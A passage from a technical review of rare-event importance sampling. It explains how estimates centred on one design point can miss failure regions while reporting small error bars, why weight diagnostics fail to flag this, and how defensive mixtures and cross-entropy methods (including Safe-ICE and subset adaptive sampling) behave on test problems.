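where Z₁ counts only failures in the first part. The square root is the ordinary sampling error, and p₂/p is the share of the failure probability that the estimate leaves out. For the weak form, p₁/p only needs to stay above some positive constant.

If there are finitely many dominating points, the theorem implies that it is strongly efficient to tilt towards the most significant one or, if several tie for most significant, towards a mixture of those. The other points have larger values of I, so both p₂/p and q₂ fall exponentially as γ grows.

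### What the experiments tested

On Glasserman and Wang's random walk, the one-sided tilt and the two-sided remedy performed about equally well with 10⁴ draws, even though the one-sided tilt's variance explodes. At m = 100, the one-sided tilt produces a sum below −1.5m with probability less than 10⁻⁹⁸. Missing these sums introduces little error because the lower side accounts for only 0.8% of p at m = 10 and two millionths of p at m = 30.

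A second experiment follows a random walk of ten steps, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, with a correlation of −0.02 between any two steps. Failure occurs if the running sum reaches a fixed level at any step, which gives ten half-spaces and ten dominating points. The most significant point corresponds to reaching the level at the last step, when the sum's variance is largest. At σ = 0.2, using one point gave an estimate of (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10⁻⁸ and using all ten gave (9.23 ± 1.12) × 10⁻⁸, each from 10⁴ draws. A run with 10⁷ draws gave 9.51 × 10⁻⁸. The extra points doubled the width of the interval without clearly improving accuracy.

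For the MNIST network, estimates with between 1 and 41 dominating points were almost indistinguishable, and they agreed with crude Monte Carlo wherever crude runs were feasible. The network is cheap enough to evaluate that Bai and colleagues could obtain reference values from 10¹⁰ crude runs:

| σ | p | Share in the first half-space | Share added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 78% | 11% |
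| 0.19 | 4.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% | 12% |
| 0.18 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% | 12% |
| 0.17 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ | 81% | 13% |

A proposal centred at one point can estimate all of p, even though that point's half-space holds only about 80% of it, because some draws also reach the failures outside that half-space. There were 85 to 90 such draws in every 10,000 on MNIST and 39 to 141 on the ten-step walk, and they supplied most of the remaining 20% or so of p.

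Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the theorem's third condition if the first half-space is taken as the first part. They instead divide the failure set so that the second part contains only the failures less than 2β from the mirror image of the dominating point, and the theorem then applies. On the ten-step walk, that second part accounts for at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of p, and the chance that any of 10,000 draws lands there is below 1%.

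Both experiments therefore omitted points whose failures lay next to the first region, where the same proposal could reach them. They are good evidence that an analyst can ignore the many small facets of one failure region, but they provide little evidence about a separate region that the proposal cannot reach and that holds a substantial share of p. The paper includes only one such case, a two-sided version of the ten-step walk, where tilting to one of the two tied points gives an estimate of half the true value.

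### When the argument fails

Bai and colleagues close by warning about underestimation. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input is above 4 or below −4.04. The point at 4 is strictly more significant, so by the theorem a tilt towards it is strongly efficient as γ grows. At this failure probability, however, the lower region is still 84% as probable as the upper one. A draw from the tilted distribution, centred at 4, falls below −4.04 with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss the lower region and give an estimate about 46% too low.

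They consider an error of this size tolerable when the aim is to estimate the order of magnitude. They also concede that more draws would not solve the problem, because their theory requires a moderate number, and they call for diagnostics to detect it. When it is feasible to find all the dominating points, they recommend the older criteria as safer.

The loss can be much greater than half, because significance depends only on distance, while the probability of a region also depends on its shape. Suppose a system has seven standard normal inputs, v and w₁ to w₆, and fails if v ≥ 4 + |w|²/2 or v ≤ −4.5. The nearest failure point is at v = 4, but the boundary there curves away in six directions. Each reduces the region's probability by a factor of about √5, leaving at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The other region has a flat boundary and a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. A draw from a distribution tilted to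 the most significant point reaches this second region with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷, so in practice the estimate includes less than 7% of p.

The asymptotic ranking eventually becomes correct. If all distances in this example double, the nearest point accounts for more than 95% of p, but p is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The MNIST table also shows how slowly this can happen. The second point's share should approach zero as the noise shrinks, but it rises over the whole range tested. At σ = 0.2, the fourth point contributes three times as much as the third.

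The theorem also assumes that the analyst has found the most significant point. A solver could prove this for the MNIST network, but a gradient search on a simulator cannot. In the two-region example, the gradient search sometimes stops at (0, 5), and a proposal centred there will almost certainly miss the dominant region. The analyst can reasonably omit less significant points only when the search is known to have found the most significant ones.

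### How accuracy depends on the number of draws

Choi and Glynn, building on Julie Choi's 2014 dissertation, study how an estimator behaves with too few draws to converge. They consider an average of n variables and let the number of draws grow as exp(rn). For a given r, the draws reach only the failure points whose rate function under the proposal is below r. The estimate therefore approaches the probability of this smaller set, which is less than p, and rises towards p as r increases. The sample variance is little help in detecting this underestimate.

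They measure performance by the *logarithmic relative accuracy*, a number L(r) such that the relative error is about exp(−L(r)n). For a tilted proposal,

L(r) = min over failure points x of [I(x) + ½ max(r − I_q(x), 0)] − I_min,

where I_q is the rate function under the proposal and I_min is the smallest value of I in the failure set. Under the usual rule that error falls with the square root of the number of draws, L(r) is r/2. A proposal achieves this for every r exactly when it is asymptotically efficient.

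In one of Choi and Glynn's examples, the system fails when an average of n normal variables is above 1 or below −1.2, and the sampling distribution is tilted towards 1. As the number of draws grows, the accuracy improves, then stays flat for a long time, then improves again. With n = 16, the example is equivalent to a standard normal input that fails above 4 or below −4.8. After about 7,600 draws, the random error has fallen to 2.4%, which is also the share of the failure probability that lies below −4.8. With more draws, the estimate stays 2.4% too low until the number of draws approaches 10¹⁸. Crude Monte Carlo reaches a 2.4% error after about 50 million runs and is more accurate from then on. The better proposal therefore depends on the budget and the accuracy required, as Choi and Glynn conclude.

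They also compare two proposals with the same mean. The n inputs are exponential with mean 1, and failure means that their average exceeds 1.3. One proposal is the exponential tilt with mean 1.3, and the other is a normal distribution with mean 1.3 and standard deviation 1. With the same number of draws, the normal proposal gives much lower estimates than the tilt. Their formula for the required number of draws is roughly exp(nD), where D is the relative entropy per variable, a measure of how far the proposal is from the distribution of the inputs given failure. D is 0.50 for the normal proposal and 0.038 for crude Monte Carlo, so a proposal with the right mean but the wrong shape can need far more draws than crude Monte Carlo.

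In terms of L(r), a mixture does as well as its best component at each r. For example, an analyst can draw half the inputs from a tilted distribution and half from the true one. The mixture's density is at least half the true density everywhere, so no weight exceeds 2 and E[Z²] is at most 2p. In the worst case, the analyst needs about twice as many draws as crude Monte Carlo, whichever regions the tilt has missed. But the mixture protects against missed regions only when there are enough draws from the true distribution to find those regions on their own. In the two-region example with a tilt to (0, 5), 10,000 draws would include 5,000 from the true distribution, and the expected number of these with u₁ above 4 is 0.16.

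## Why an importance-sampling estimate can look precise and be far too low

An analyst who samples around the wrong design point usually gets no warning. The error bar comes from the same draws as the estimate, so a failure region that no draw reached affects neither. The two-region example, where the system fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5, is simple enough that every relevant figure follows directly from the normal distribution.

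### Ten thousand draws around (0, 5)

Suppose the gradient search has stopped at (0, 5), and the analyst draws 10,000 inputs from a normal distribution with that centre and unit variances. The weight of a draw is

w = exp(12.5 − 5u₂),

which does not depend on u₁. About half the draws have u₂ above 5 and fail, each with a weight of at most exp(−12.5), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Their contribution to the estimate averages Φ(−5) = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and their contribution to the second moment is exp(25) Φ(−10) = 5.49 × 10⁻¹³. The relative error calculated from such draws is therefore about

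√(5.49 × 10⁻¹³ / (2.87 × 10⁻⁷)² − 1) / √10,000 = 0.024.

The analyst reports a probability of (2.87 ± 0.13) × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. The true value is 3.20 × 10⁻⁵, which is 111 times as large and more than 4,600 reported standard errors away.

The true relative error is calculated from the second moment over the whole failure set, exp(25) × (Φ(−4) + Φ(−10)) = 2.28 × 10⁶. This gives a relative error of about 470,000, compared with the reported 0.024. The estimate of p has a standard deviation of 15, even though p cannot exceed 1.

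The two figures differ because the sample variance is computed only from the points the analyst drew. Almost all of the true variance comes from draws with u₁ above 4 and u₂ far below 5, which have very large weights. The weight is about 270,000 near the missed design point (4, 0), but a draw with u₁ above 4 and u₂ below 2 occurs only once in 23 million draws.

A run can draw a point in the missed region and still give an estimate that is far too low. About 27% of runs contain a draw with u₁ above 4. Because the two inputs are independent, such a draw usually has u₂ near 5 and a weight near 4 × 10⁻⁶, like the failures already in the sample. The estimate averages over 10,000 draws, so that weight changes it by about 0.1%. To bring the estimate up to p, the draw would need a weight of at least 0.32, which requires u₂ below 2.73.

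| Content of the run | Share of runs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No draw with u₁ > 4 | 73% | About 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Such a draw, but too light to double the estimate | 24% | Up to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Heavy enough to double it, but not to reach p | 2.5% | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heavy enough to reach or exceed p | 0.4% | Above 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

### How the average stays right

The estimator is unbiased, so its expected value is exactly p, yet 99.6% of runs give estimates below p. The other 0.4% give estimates above p and contribute about 99% of the expected value. Half of the expected value comes from runs with a draw that has u₁ above 4 and u₂ below 0. One run in 11 million contains such a draw, and the mean estimate in those runs is about 174.

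Repeating the calculation with fresh random numbers gives some protection. In 100 runs, about three would come out at least twice as high as the rest, which should make the analyst suspicious. These high estimates occur because the two design points lie in perpendicular directions, so a draw can cross u₁ = 4 by chance while u₂ stays moderately close to 5. If the regions lie on opposite sides of the origin, repeated runs agree with each other and give no such warning.

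### A random walk that can fail on either side

Bai and colleagues tested this with the two-sided version of their ten-step random walk. The system fails if the running sum reaches a fixed level in either direction, so each direction accounts for half of p. They compared a proposal centred at one of the two nearest dominating points with a mixture centred at all twenty, with 10,000 draws for each. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the reference values come from 10⁷ draws.

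| σ | One point | All twenty points | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | (3.18 ± 0.18) × 10⁻⁴ | (6.15 ± 0.47) × 10⁻⁴ | 6.45 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.26 | (3.57 ± 0.29) × 10⁻⁵ | (7.53 ± 0.68) × 10⁻⁵ | 7.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.20 | (9.43 ± 0.63) × 10⁻⁸ | (1.93 ± 0.24) × 10⁻⁷ | 1.90 × 10⁻⁷ |

At σ = 0.2, the interval extends 6.7% on either side of the one-point estimate and 12% on either side of the mixture estimate. An analyst who compared only the error bars would prefer the one-point estimate, which is wrong by a factor of two.

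For the same σ, Bai and colleagues calculate a 0.6% chance that any of the 10,000 draws lands in the missed part of the failure set. This overstates the chance of finding the other side, because their missed part again includes some failures on the side that the proposal covers. The same calculation gives 0.4% for the one-sided walk, which has no other side. Setting the level to 3 reproduces their probabilities. At that level, the opposite boundary is more than ten standard deviations from the proposal's mean at every step, and the chance that any of the 10,000 draws reaches it is about 10⁻²⁰.

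The estimate misses a larger share of the true probability when there are more regions. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) considers four half-spaces placed symmetrically around the origin. With a proposal tilted towards one of them, the estimate settles at a quarter of the true probability, again with a small reported error.

Error bars can also be too narrow when the missed points lie right next to the region that the proposal covers. On the MNIST classifier, Bai and colleagues repeated the one-point calculation many times and checked how often the nominal 95% interval contained the reference value. It did so in only 87% to 89% of repetitions at three of the four noise levels. They also propose a wider interval,

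p̂ ± ( √(2V log(4/α)/n) + 7M log(4/α) / (3(n − 1)) ),

where V is the sample variance, 1 − α is the confidence level and M is the largest weight possible in the half-spaces that the proposal covers. This interval contained the reference value in almost 98% of repetitions or more on all their test problems with one-sided or negligible second regions. In the two-region example, however, it only widens the range from ±0.13 × 10⁻⁷ to ±0.24 × 10⁻⁷. The formula takes M to be 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, the largest weight beyond (0, 5), whereas failures near (4, 0) have weights of around 270,000.

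### What the weight diagnostics report

Analysts have several checks for importance sampling that use the weights rather than the estimate. The most common is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of draws when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, suggest measuring the largest weight as a share of the sum of all the weights. They average this share over repeated runs and accept the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%.

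A third check, from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. With S weights, it uses the largest S/5 or 3√S, whichever is fewer. The fitted shape parameter k̂ describes how heavy the tail is. According to *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015), the weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5, and results are good in practice up to about 0.7.

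Only failing draws contribute to the estimate, so it is natural to apply these checks to their weights. The table compares the proposal at (0, 5) with one at (4, 0), which covers the dominant region and typically gives an estimate within a few per cent of p.

| Check on the failing draws | Centred at (0, 5) | Centred at (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size, out of about 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
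| Largest weight as a share of the total | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Pareto shape k̂ | Negative | Negative |
| Typical estimate divided by p | 0.009 | 0.99 |

Both proposals pass every check by a wide margin. The estimated Pareto shape is negative because the weights beyond each design point are bounded, which is the lightest kind of tail the method can detect. Pareto smoothing cannot add the missing weight, because it replaces the largest weights with smoother values capped at the largest weight observed.

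The checks give warnings for both proposals when they are applied to all the draws, including the safe ones. The effective sample size is a few dozen at most, the largest weight far exceeds 1% of the total, and k̂ is well above 0.7. These figures measure how well the draws could represent the whole input distribution, most of which lies near the origin, where neither proposal samples. A good rare-event proposal should avoid that region, so the warnings don't distinguish the estimate that is 111 times too low from the accurate one.

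Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own check that has the same structure as a missed region. The sampler draws uniformly from the numbers 1 to N, while the true distribution puts slightly more than half its probability on N and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Every number except N then has weight ½. If N is a million, 1,000 draws miss N with probability 99.9%. When they do, all the weights are equal, so the sample variance is zero and the estimate of the total probability is ½ instead of 1.

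### Stopping when the variance looks small

A common rule is to keep drawing until the estimated error falls below a tolerance. In the two-region example, with a tolerance of 5% on the estimated relative error, sampling around (0, 5) would typically stop after about 2,300 draws.

Chatterjee and Diaconis consider this kind of rule fundamentally flawed. They prove that for any tolerance ε, the estimated variance will fall below ε within a certain number of draws with probability at least 1 − 4ε. That number depends only on ε, not on the true distribution, the proposal or the suitably scaled quantity being estimated. Some problems need far more draws than that to converge, so passing the test does not show convergence. The bound is of conceptual interest only, since for ε = 0.1 it is about 2 × 10³⁰³ draws. But their numerical example shows the problem at ordinary sample sizes. They estimated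 a quantity known to equal 1 by sampling from one binomial distribution and weighting towards another. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a million draws, even when the actual error was much larger.

Chatterjee and Diaconis accept that an accurate estimate has a small sample variance, but they object to inferring accuracy from a small variance. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (Agarwal, Vats and Elvira, 2021) proposes a more careful rule that is closely connected to the effective sample size and handles several quantities at once. Its guarantees are asymptotic, so they do not rule out stopping too early because the samples have missed a failure region. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspected, but did not prove, that their criticism might extend to self-normalised diagnostics, which divide by the sum of the weights. They expect problems with any diagnostic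 that is itself an importance-sampling estimate.

### How many draws would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis also derive the number of draws that importance sampling needs. Let f_F be the true distribution of the inputs given failure, with density f/p on the failure set. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the proposal q from f_F is

D = E[log(f_F(Y)/q(Y))], with Y drawn from f_F.

This is the relative entropy that Choi and Glynn use, computed here for all the inputs together. The required number of draws is again roughly exp(D). The ratio of the estimate to p is probably close to 1 with many more draws than this, and the estimate is probably too low with many fewer.

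For the proposal at (0, 5), log(f_F/q) equals 12.5 − 5u₂ − log p on the failure set. The average of u₂ over true failures is 0.05, so D = 12.5 − 0.2 + 10.35 = 22.6, and exp(D) is about 7 × 10⁹. Most of D comes from the distance between the proposal and the missed region. For a normal proposal with unit variances, D includes half the squared distance from the proposal's centre to the average failure. The average failure here is at about (4.2, 0), which makes this term 21.

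*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that such a law also gives a limit on D for a given number of draws. For ten thousand draws, the limit is about 9.2.

The threshold at exp(D) draws is sharp only if log(f_F/q) varies little from one failure to another. Here its standard deviation is 5.5, which spreads the threshold over a range from about exp(D)/250 to 250 exp(D). With 7 × 10⁹ draws, the estimate would usually still be less than half of p.

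*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate threshold with an exact condition. As the problem changes and the number of draws n grows, the ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if f_F(Y)/(n q(Y)) tends to zero in probability. This quantity is the amount a typical failure Y would add to the ratio if it appeared among the draws. With 10,000 draws around (0, 5), a failure at (4, 0) would add 840,000 to a ratio that should be 1.

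They also show that the proposal must produce failures with probability at least exp(−D), so a small D guarantees frequent failures. But failures can also be frequent when D is large. For example, half of the draws around (0, 5) fail, although D is 22.6.

For the proposal at (4, 0), by contrast, exp(D) is only about 5. The variance formula gives a far larger sample size because of the heavily weighted failures beyond u₂ = 5, but these are too rare to have much effect on D, which is an average of logarithms. The sample-size law therefore supports the argument for probabilistic efficiency when the missed region is negligible, but it also shows that the proposal at (0, 5) is inadequate, because the region it misses holds almost all of p. Calculating D requires knowing how the failures are distributed, and Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that this makes their formula of little direct use in practice.

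### Mixing in the true distribution

A *defensive mixture* generalises the half-and-half mixture of true and tilted distributions. A share α of the draws comes from the true distribution, or another safe one, and the rest from the chosen proposal q₀:

q = αf + (1 − α)q₀, so that w = f/q ≤ 1/α.

*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) recommends including such a component, though the variance may still be far above that of a good proposal. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) explains that a larger α lowers the ceiling on the weights but brings the method closer to crude Monte Carlo.

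With α = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10. In the two-region example, the true relative error of an estimate from 10,000 draws falls from 470,000 to 5.5. But only 1,000 of those draws come from the true distribution, and the expected number of these with u₁ above 4 is 0.03. In 97% of runs there are none, and the estimate stays near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a reported relative error of about 0.025. In the other 3%, a single failure with a weight of nearly 10 adds 0.001 to the estimate, making it about 31 times the true probability.

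The overshoot is at least detectable, because one draw supplies nearly all of the estimate and the reported relative error is close to 1. The analyst can then use that draw to locate the missed region, add a component there and start again. To have a 95% chance of finding the region this way, the analyst needs about 95,000 draws from the true distribution, or 950,000 draws from the whole mixture.

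The table gives the results of 10,000 draws from several proposals. Relative errors are fractions, so 0.03 means 3%.

| Proposal | Usual estimate | Usual reported relative error | True relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred at (0, 5) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.024 | 470,000 |
| The same, with 10% true draws | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 | 5.5 |
| Centred at (4, 0) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.021 | 500 |
| Equal mixture of both centres | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.031 | 0.031 |
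| Both centres, with 10% true draws | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Crude Monte Carlo | 0 | Undefined | 1.8 |

Adding a defensive component increases the error only slightly when the other components are well placed. For the mixture of both centres, the relative error rises from 3.1% to 3.3%. The component's share of the mixture matters more when an algorithm has learned the proposal from data. The error bound in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) has one term that grows with the defensive share and another that divides a measure of the learning error by that share. A very small share therefore gives little protection against a badly learned proposal.

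Because the weights have a known ceiling, the analyst can also compute a confidence limit that holds even if a region is missing. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to certify how often a controlled system fails from a given set of starting states. In the two-region example, the wider interval of Bai and colleagues remains valid if M is set to 10, the true ceiling for the defensive mixture. Its upper end is then about 0.01, roughly 300 times the true probability, even in a typical run whose ordinary error bar is 2.5%.

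## Learning the sampling distribution with the cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* can find failures when the analyst doesn't know where they are. It samples from the true input distribution, keeps the draws that come closest to failure, fits a new proposal distribution to them, and repeats with draws from that proposal. Tito Homem-de-Mello and Reuven Rubinstein applied it to rare events in 2002. The method needs no gradients or list of design points, but its proposal can stop covering a failure region long before any draw fails.

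### From the ideal proposal to a fitted one

The ideal proposal is the distribution of the inputs given failure, f_F = 1_F f/p. Every draw from it would have weight p, so the estimate would have no variance. Nobody can use it directly, because it requires knowing p and F. The cross-entropy method instead picks a family of distributions q(x; v) with adjustable parameters v, such as the normal distributions, and looks for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from f_F:

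D(v) = E[log f_F(Y)] − E[log q(Y; v)], with Y drawn from f_F.

This is the same D that sets the required number of draws, roughly exp(D), so it is a sensible quantity to minimise. The first term does not depend on v. Minimising D therefore means maximising the second expectation, which is proportional to

∫ 1_F(x) f(x) log q(x; v) dx.

Given N draws x₁, …, x_N from some earlier proposal q(x; v′), the importance-sampling estimate of this integral is proportional to

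Σ 1_F(xᵢ) wᵢ log q(xᵢ; v), with wᵢ = f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ; v′).

Maximising this sum is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that only failing draws count and each counts in proportion to its weight. For a normal family the solution is explicit:

μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ and Σ_new = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ / Σ wᵢ,

where the sums run over the failing draws. The fitted normal has the same mean and covariance as the weighted failures.

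At the start there are usually no failing draws to fit. The algorithm therefore uses an easier target and tightens it:

1. Set the proposal equal to the true input distribution.
2. Draw N inputs from the proposal and compute g for each.
3. Choose the threshold b so that a fraction ρ of the draws have g ≤ b. If b is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Refit the proposal by weighted maximum likelihood, using the draws with g ≤ b.
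5. If b is above zero, return to step 2. Otherwise, draw a fresh sample from the new proposal and estimate p by importance sampling.

Helal and Elvira cite 0.1 to 0.3 as an efficient range for ρ.

### Two rounds on the two-region example

Take the system that fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5, with Breitung's kinked g and ρ = 0.1. The normal distribution with the smallest D is centred at (4.19, 0.05), inside the region that holds 99% of p. The objective is therefore sound, but the algorithm only works towards it through the intermediate thresholds. With a single normal and enough draws to make random error negligible, the first two rounds go as follows:

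| Round | Centre of the draws | Threshold b | Draws kept | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.685 | u₁ > 1.65 or u₂ > 1.615 | (0.97, 1.03) |
| 2 | (0.97, 1.03) | 0.224 | u₁ > 3.78 or u₂ > 2.76 | (0.11, 2.98) |

In the first round, about half of the kept draws lie in each direction. The fitted normal stretches between the two groups, with standard deviations of about 1.3 and a correlation of −0.68, and its centre is in the safe set. Because g falls faster with u₂ than with u₁, the threshold in the second round admits values of u₂ that are much less extreme than the values of u₁ it admits. After weighting, the draws with u₁ above 3.78 have only 2.7% of the total weight, so the fitted normal moves to the wrong region.

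The third threshold is about 0.126, so the threshold set is u₁ above 3.87 or u₂ above 3.74. The half-plane u₁ > 3.87 now contains 37% of the set's probability, so an exact refit would move the proposal part of the way back toward it. But a draw from the current proposal lands there with probability 0.0007, so about half of all runs with 1,000 draws per round have no draw there. In those runs, the next proposal is centred near (0, 4) with a standard deviation of 1 in u₁, and only about one draw in 20,000 has u₁ above 3.9. The threshold then usually falls to zero along u₂, and the method returns about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, less than a hundredth of p.

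Stretching the proposal is a milder problem than settling on one region. Suppose that a single standard normal input causes failure above 4 or below −4. The best-fitting normal has mean 0 and standard deviation 4.23, so it covers both sides, and about a third of its draws fail. It needs 1,750 draws for a 10% error, about four times the 450 needed by an equal mixture of normals centred at 4 and −4.

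### How a mixture loses a region

Nolan Kurtz and Junho Song published a version in 2013 that uses a mixture of normal distributions, so that each component can cover a different region. The draws are not labelled by region, so the analyst fits the mixture with the *expectation–maximisation algorithm*. The algorithm splits each draw among the components in proportion to the probability that each component produced it, refits each component to its share of the draws, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

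A mixture can still fail on the two-region example. In the first round, two components fit the kept draws well, with centres near (2.07, 0) and (0, 2.04) and about half the weight each. Typical values of g are 0.64 for draws from the component at (2.07, 0) and 0.3 for draws from the other, so the best tenth in the second round comes almost entirely from the component at (0, 2.04). The threshold is 0.263, which requires u₁ above 3.74 or u₂ above 2.37. The component at (2.07, 0) has a standard deviation of only 0.38 along u₁, so about four in a million of its draws exceed 3.74. Among 1,000 draws from the mixture, the expected number with u₁ above 3.74 is 0.05.

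So in about 95% of runs, the refit includes no draws in the direction of the region that holds 99% of p, and both components move to the other region. Even an exact refit would give the region with 99% of p only 1% of the weight, because that is its share of the threshold set at b = 0.263.

The outcome depends on how g behaves in the safe set. With g = min(4 − u₁, 5 − u₂), which describes the same failure set, the same procedure moves toward (4, 0). The outcome also depends on ρ. With ρ = 0.3 and Breitung's g, draws from both components pass the second threshold. Helal and Elvira write that ρ affects only the efficiency of their own method, but in the basic cross-entropy method it can also determine which failure regions the sampling distribution continues to cover.

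### Smoothed indicators and directional mixtures

Iason Papaioannou, Sebastian Geyer and Daniel Straub changed both the threshold and the mixture in their improved cross-entropy method of 2019. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, describe it in detail. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth function,

h_t(u) = Φ(−g(u)/σ_t),

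and fits the proposal in round t to the density proportional to h_t(u) f(u). When σ_t is large, h_t is close to ½ everywhere. As σ_t falls to zero, h_t approaches 1 for failures and 0 for safe points. Every draw contributes to the fit with weight h_t f/q, so the method does not throw away 90% of its runs. It lowers σ_t until the coefficient of variation of these weights is as close as possible to a chosen target. It stops when the ratio 1_F/h_t varies little enough across the draws.

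Smoothing avoids a sudden cut-off but still ranks the draws by g. In the two-region example, the points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally likely under the input distribution, but g is 0.55 at the first and 0.2 at the second. At σ_t = 0.1, h_t is 2 × 10⁻⁸ at the first point and 0.02 at the second. The fitted distribution can therefore lose the dominant region, much as it does with a sharp threshold.

The new mixture describes a point by its distance r from the origin and its direction a, a vector of length 1. Each component is the product of two distributions:

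- a *von Mises–Fisher distribution* for the direction, with density proportional to exp(κμ·a), which concentrates around the unit vector μ more tightly as κ increases;
- a *Nakagami distribution* for the distance, with density proportional to r^(2m−1) exp(−mr²/Ω).

With m = d/2 and Ω = d, the Nakagami distribution is exactly the distribution of the distance from the origin for d standard normal inputs. This form works better than a normal mixture when there are many inputs, because normal components then degenerate. Each of its components covers a cone of directions, which suits failure regions that lie in different directions from the origin.

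### Choosing the number of components

In the improved method, the analyst must choose the number of components K in advance, although the number of regions is usually unknown. A larger K can make the estimate worse. Gao and Karniadakis tested a four-branch series system in which two of the four regions hold most of the probability. In the hardest setting, the method's average estimate was within 4% of the true value with K = 2. With K = 4, the average was 58% off, and estimates from separate runs varied by 100%. They suspect that unbalanced component weights are the cause.

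Their own method, Safe-ICE, starts with 20 components and removes those it judges redundant. Let π_k be the weight of component k and π_k^EM the weight that an ordinary refit would give it. The method uses

π_k(new) = π_k^EM + βπ_k (log π_k − Σ_s π_s log π_s),

and deletes any component whose new weight is zero or negative. A component loses weight if log π_k is below the weighted average of the logarithms, so small components shrink and large ones grow. The strength β starts at 1 in each round and then adapts. For example, if the current weights are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and an ordinary refit would leave them unchanged, the first step deletes the smallest component. The rule has no means of knowing whether a small component is a duplicate or the only one covering a real failure region.

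To find such regions, Safe-ICE pairs each component with a heavy-tailed one. The heavy-tailed component has the same distribution of directions, but its distance follows an inverse Nakagami distribution, whose density falls only as a power of r. All the early draws come from the heavy-tailed components. As σ_t falls, their share shrinks along a cosine curve towards zero. Unlike the defensive mixtures described earlier, this mixture therefore has almost no protective component left when the method computes its estimate, so the final samples are unlikely to recover a region that the early rounds missed or the pruning removed.

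### A test with three regions

Gao and Karniadakis compared the methods on a problem with two standard normal inputs that fails when either

z − 1 − u₂ + exp(−u₁²/10) + (u₁/5)⁴ ≤ 0 or z²/2 − u₁u₂ ≤ 0.

One failure region lies above the origin, another where both inputs are large and positive, and the third where both are large and negative. Raising z from 3 to 4.5 makes failure rarer. Each calculation used 1,000 draws per round and was repeated 50 times. The reference values come from 10⁸ crude Monte Carlo runs. The table gives the error of the average estimate, followed by the coefficient of variation across the 50 repetitions.

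| z | Safe-ICE | Improved method, K = 3 | Improved method, K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.3%, 5% | 2%, 61% | 6%, 20% |
| 3.5 | 1%, 6% | 15%, 32% | 16%, 14% |
| 4.0 | 4%, 10% | 23%, 18% | 27%, 19% |
| 4.5 | 8%, 15% | 24%, 7% | 31%, 32% |

With K = 3, the scatter falls from 61% to 7% while the error rises from 2% to 24%. Gao and Karniadakis attribute the error to the light-tailed draws failing to identify one of the regions. Integrating the density over the failure set supports this. At z = 4.5, p is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, and the region where both inputs are negative accounts for 23% of it. If nearly every run missed this region, one would expect an error of about 24% with little scatter.

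Safe-ICE does much better but does not remove the problem. If its 8% error at z = 4.5 is an underestimate, missing the same region in a third of the runs would produce roughly both that error and the 15% scatter.

The answer to a test of this kind is known because g is quick enough to evaluate that 10⁸ crude runs are feasible. Researchers also know how many failure regions the test has, so they can see when a method misses one. An analyst with a slow simulator has only the estimate and its scatter, and judged on those, the improved method with K = 3 would look best at z = 4.5. Good results on such tests are evidence that a method can find the kinds of regions tested, but they do not establish that it has found every region in a new problem.

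### Keeping several proposals apart

In the two-region example, the sampler loses the dominant region because it ranks draws from both components together and keeps only the best tenth. The *subset adaptive importance sampling* of Helal and Elvira relies less on this joint ranking. It runs several normal proposals side by side and pools the best fraction ρ of each proposal's eligible draws. It then sets the next threshold near the highest value of g in the pool, so that about 90% of the pool passes when ρ = 0.1.

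With the two components from the first round, the threshold would be above 0.5 instead of 0.263, and the component at (2.07, 0) would keep some of its draws. The method then reassigns each surviving draw to the proposal with the highest density at that point, and updates each proposal's mean and covariance from the draws assigned to it. The weights use the density of the whole mixture. The final estimate averages the results of all rounds, with more influence for later rounds.

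Helal and Elvira tested this on the same three-region formula at z = 3, where p is about 3.48 × 10⁻³. They took their reference values from 10¹⁰ crude runs. With six proposals and 200 draws from each per round, the root-mean-square error over 100 repetitions was 3% of p. A rival method with one proposal and 200 draws per round had an error of 73%.

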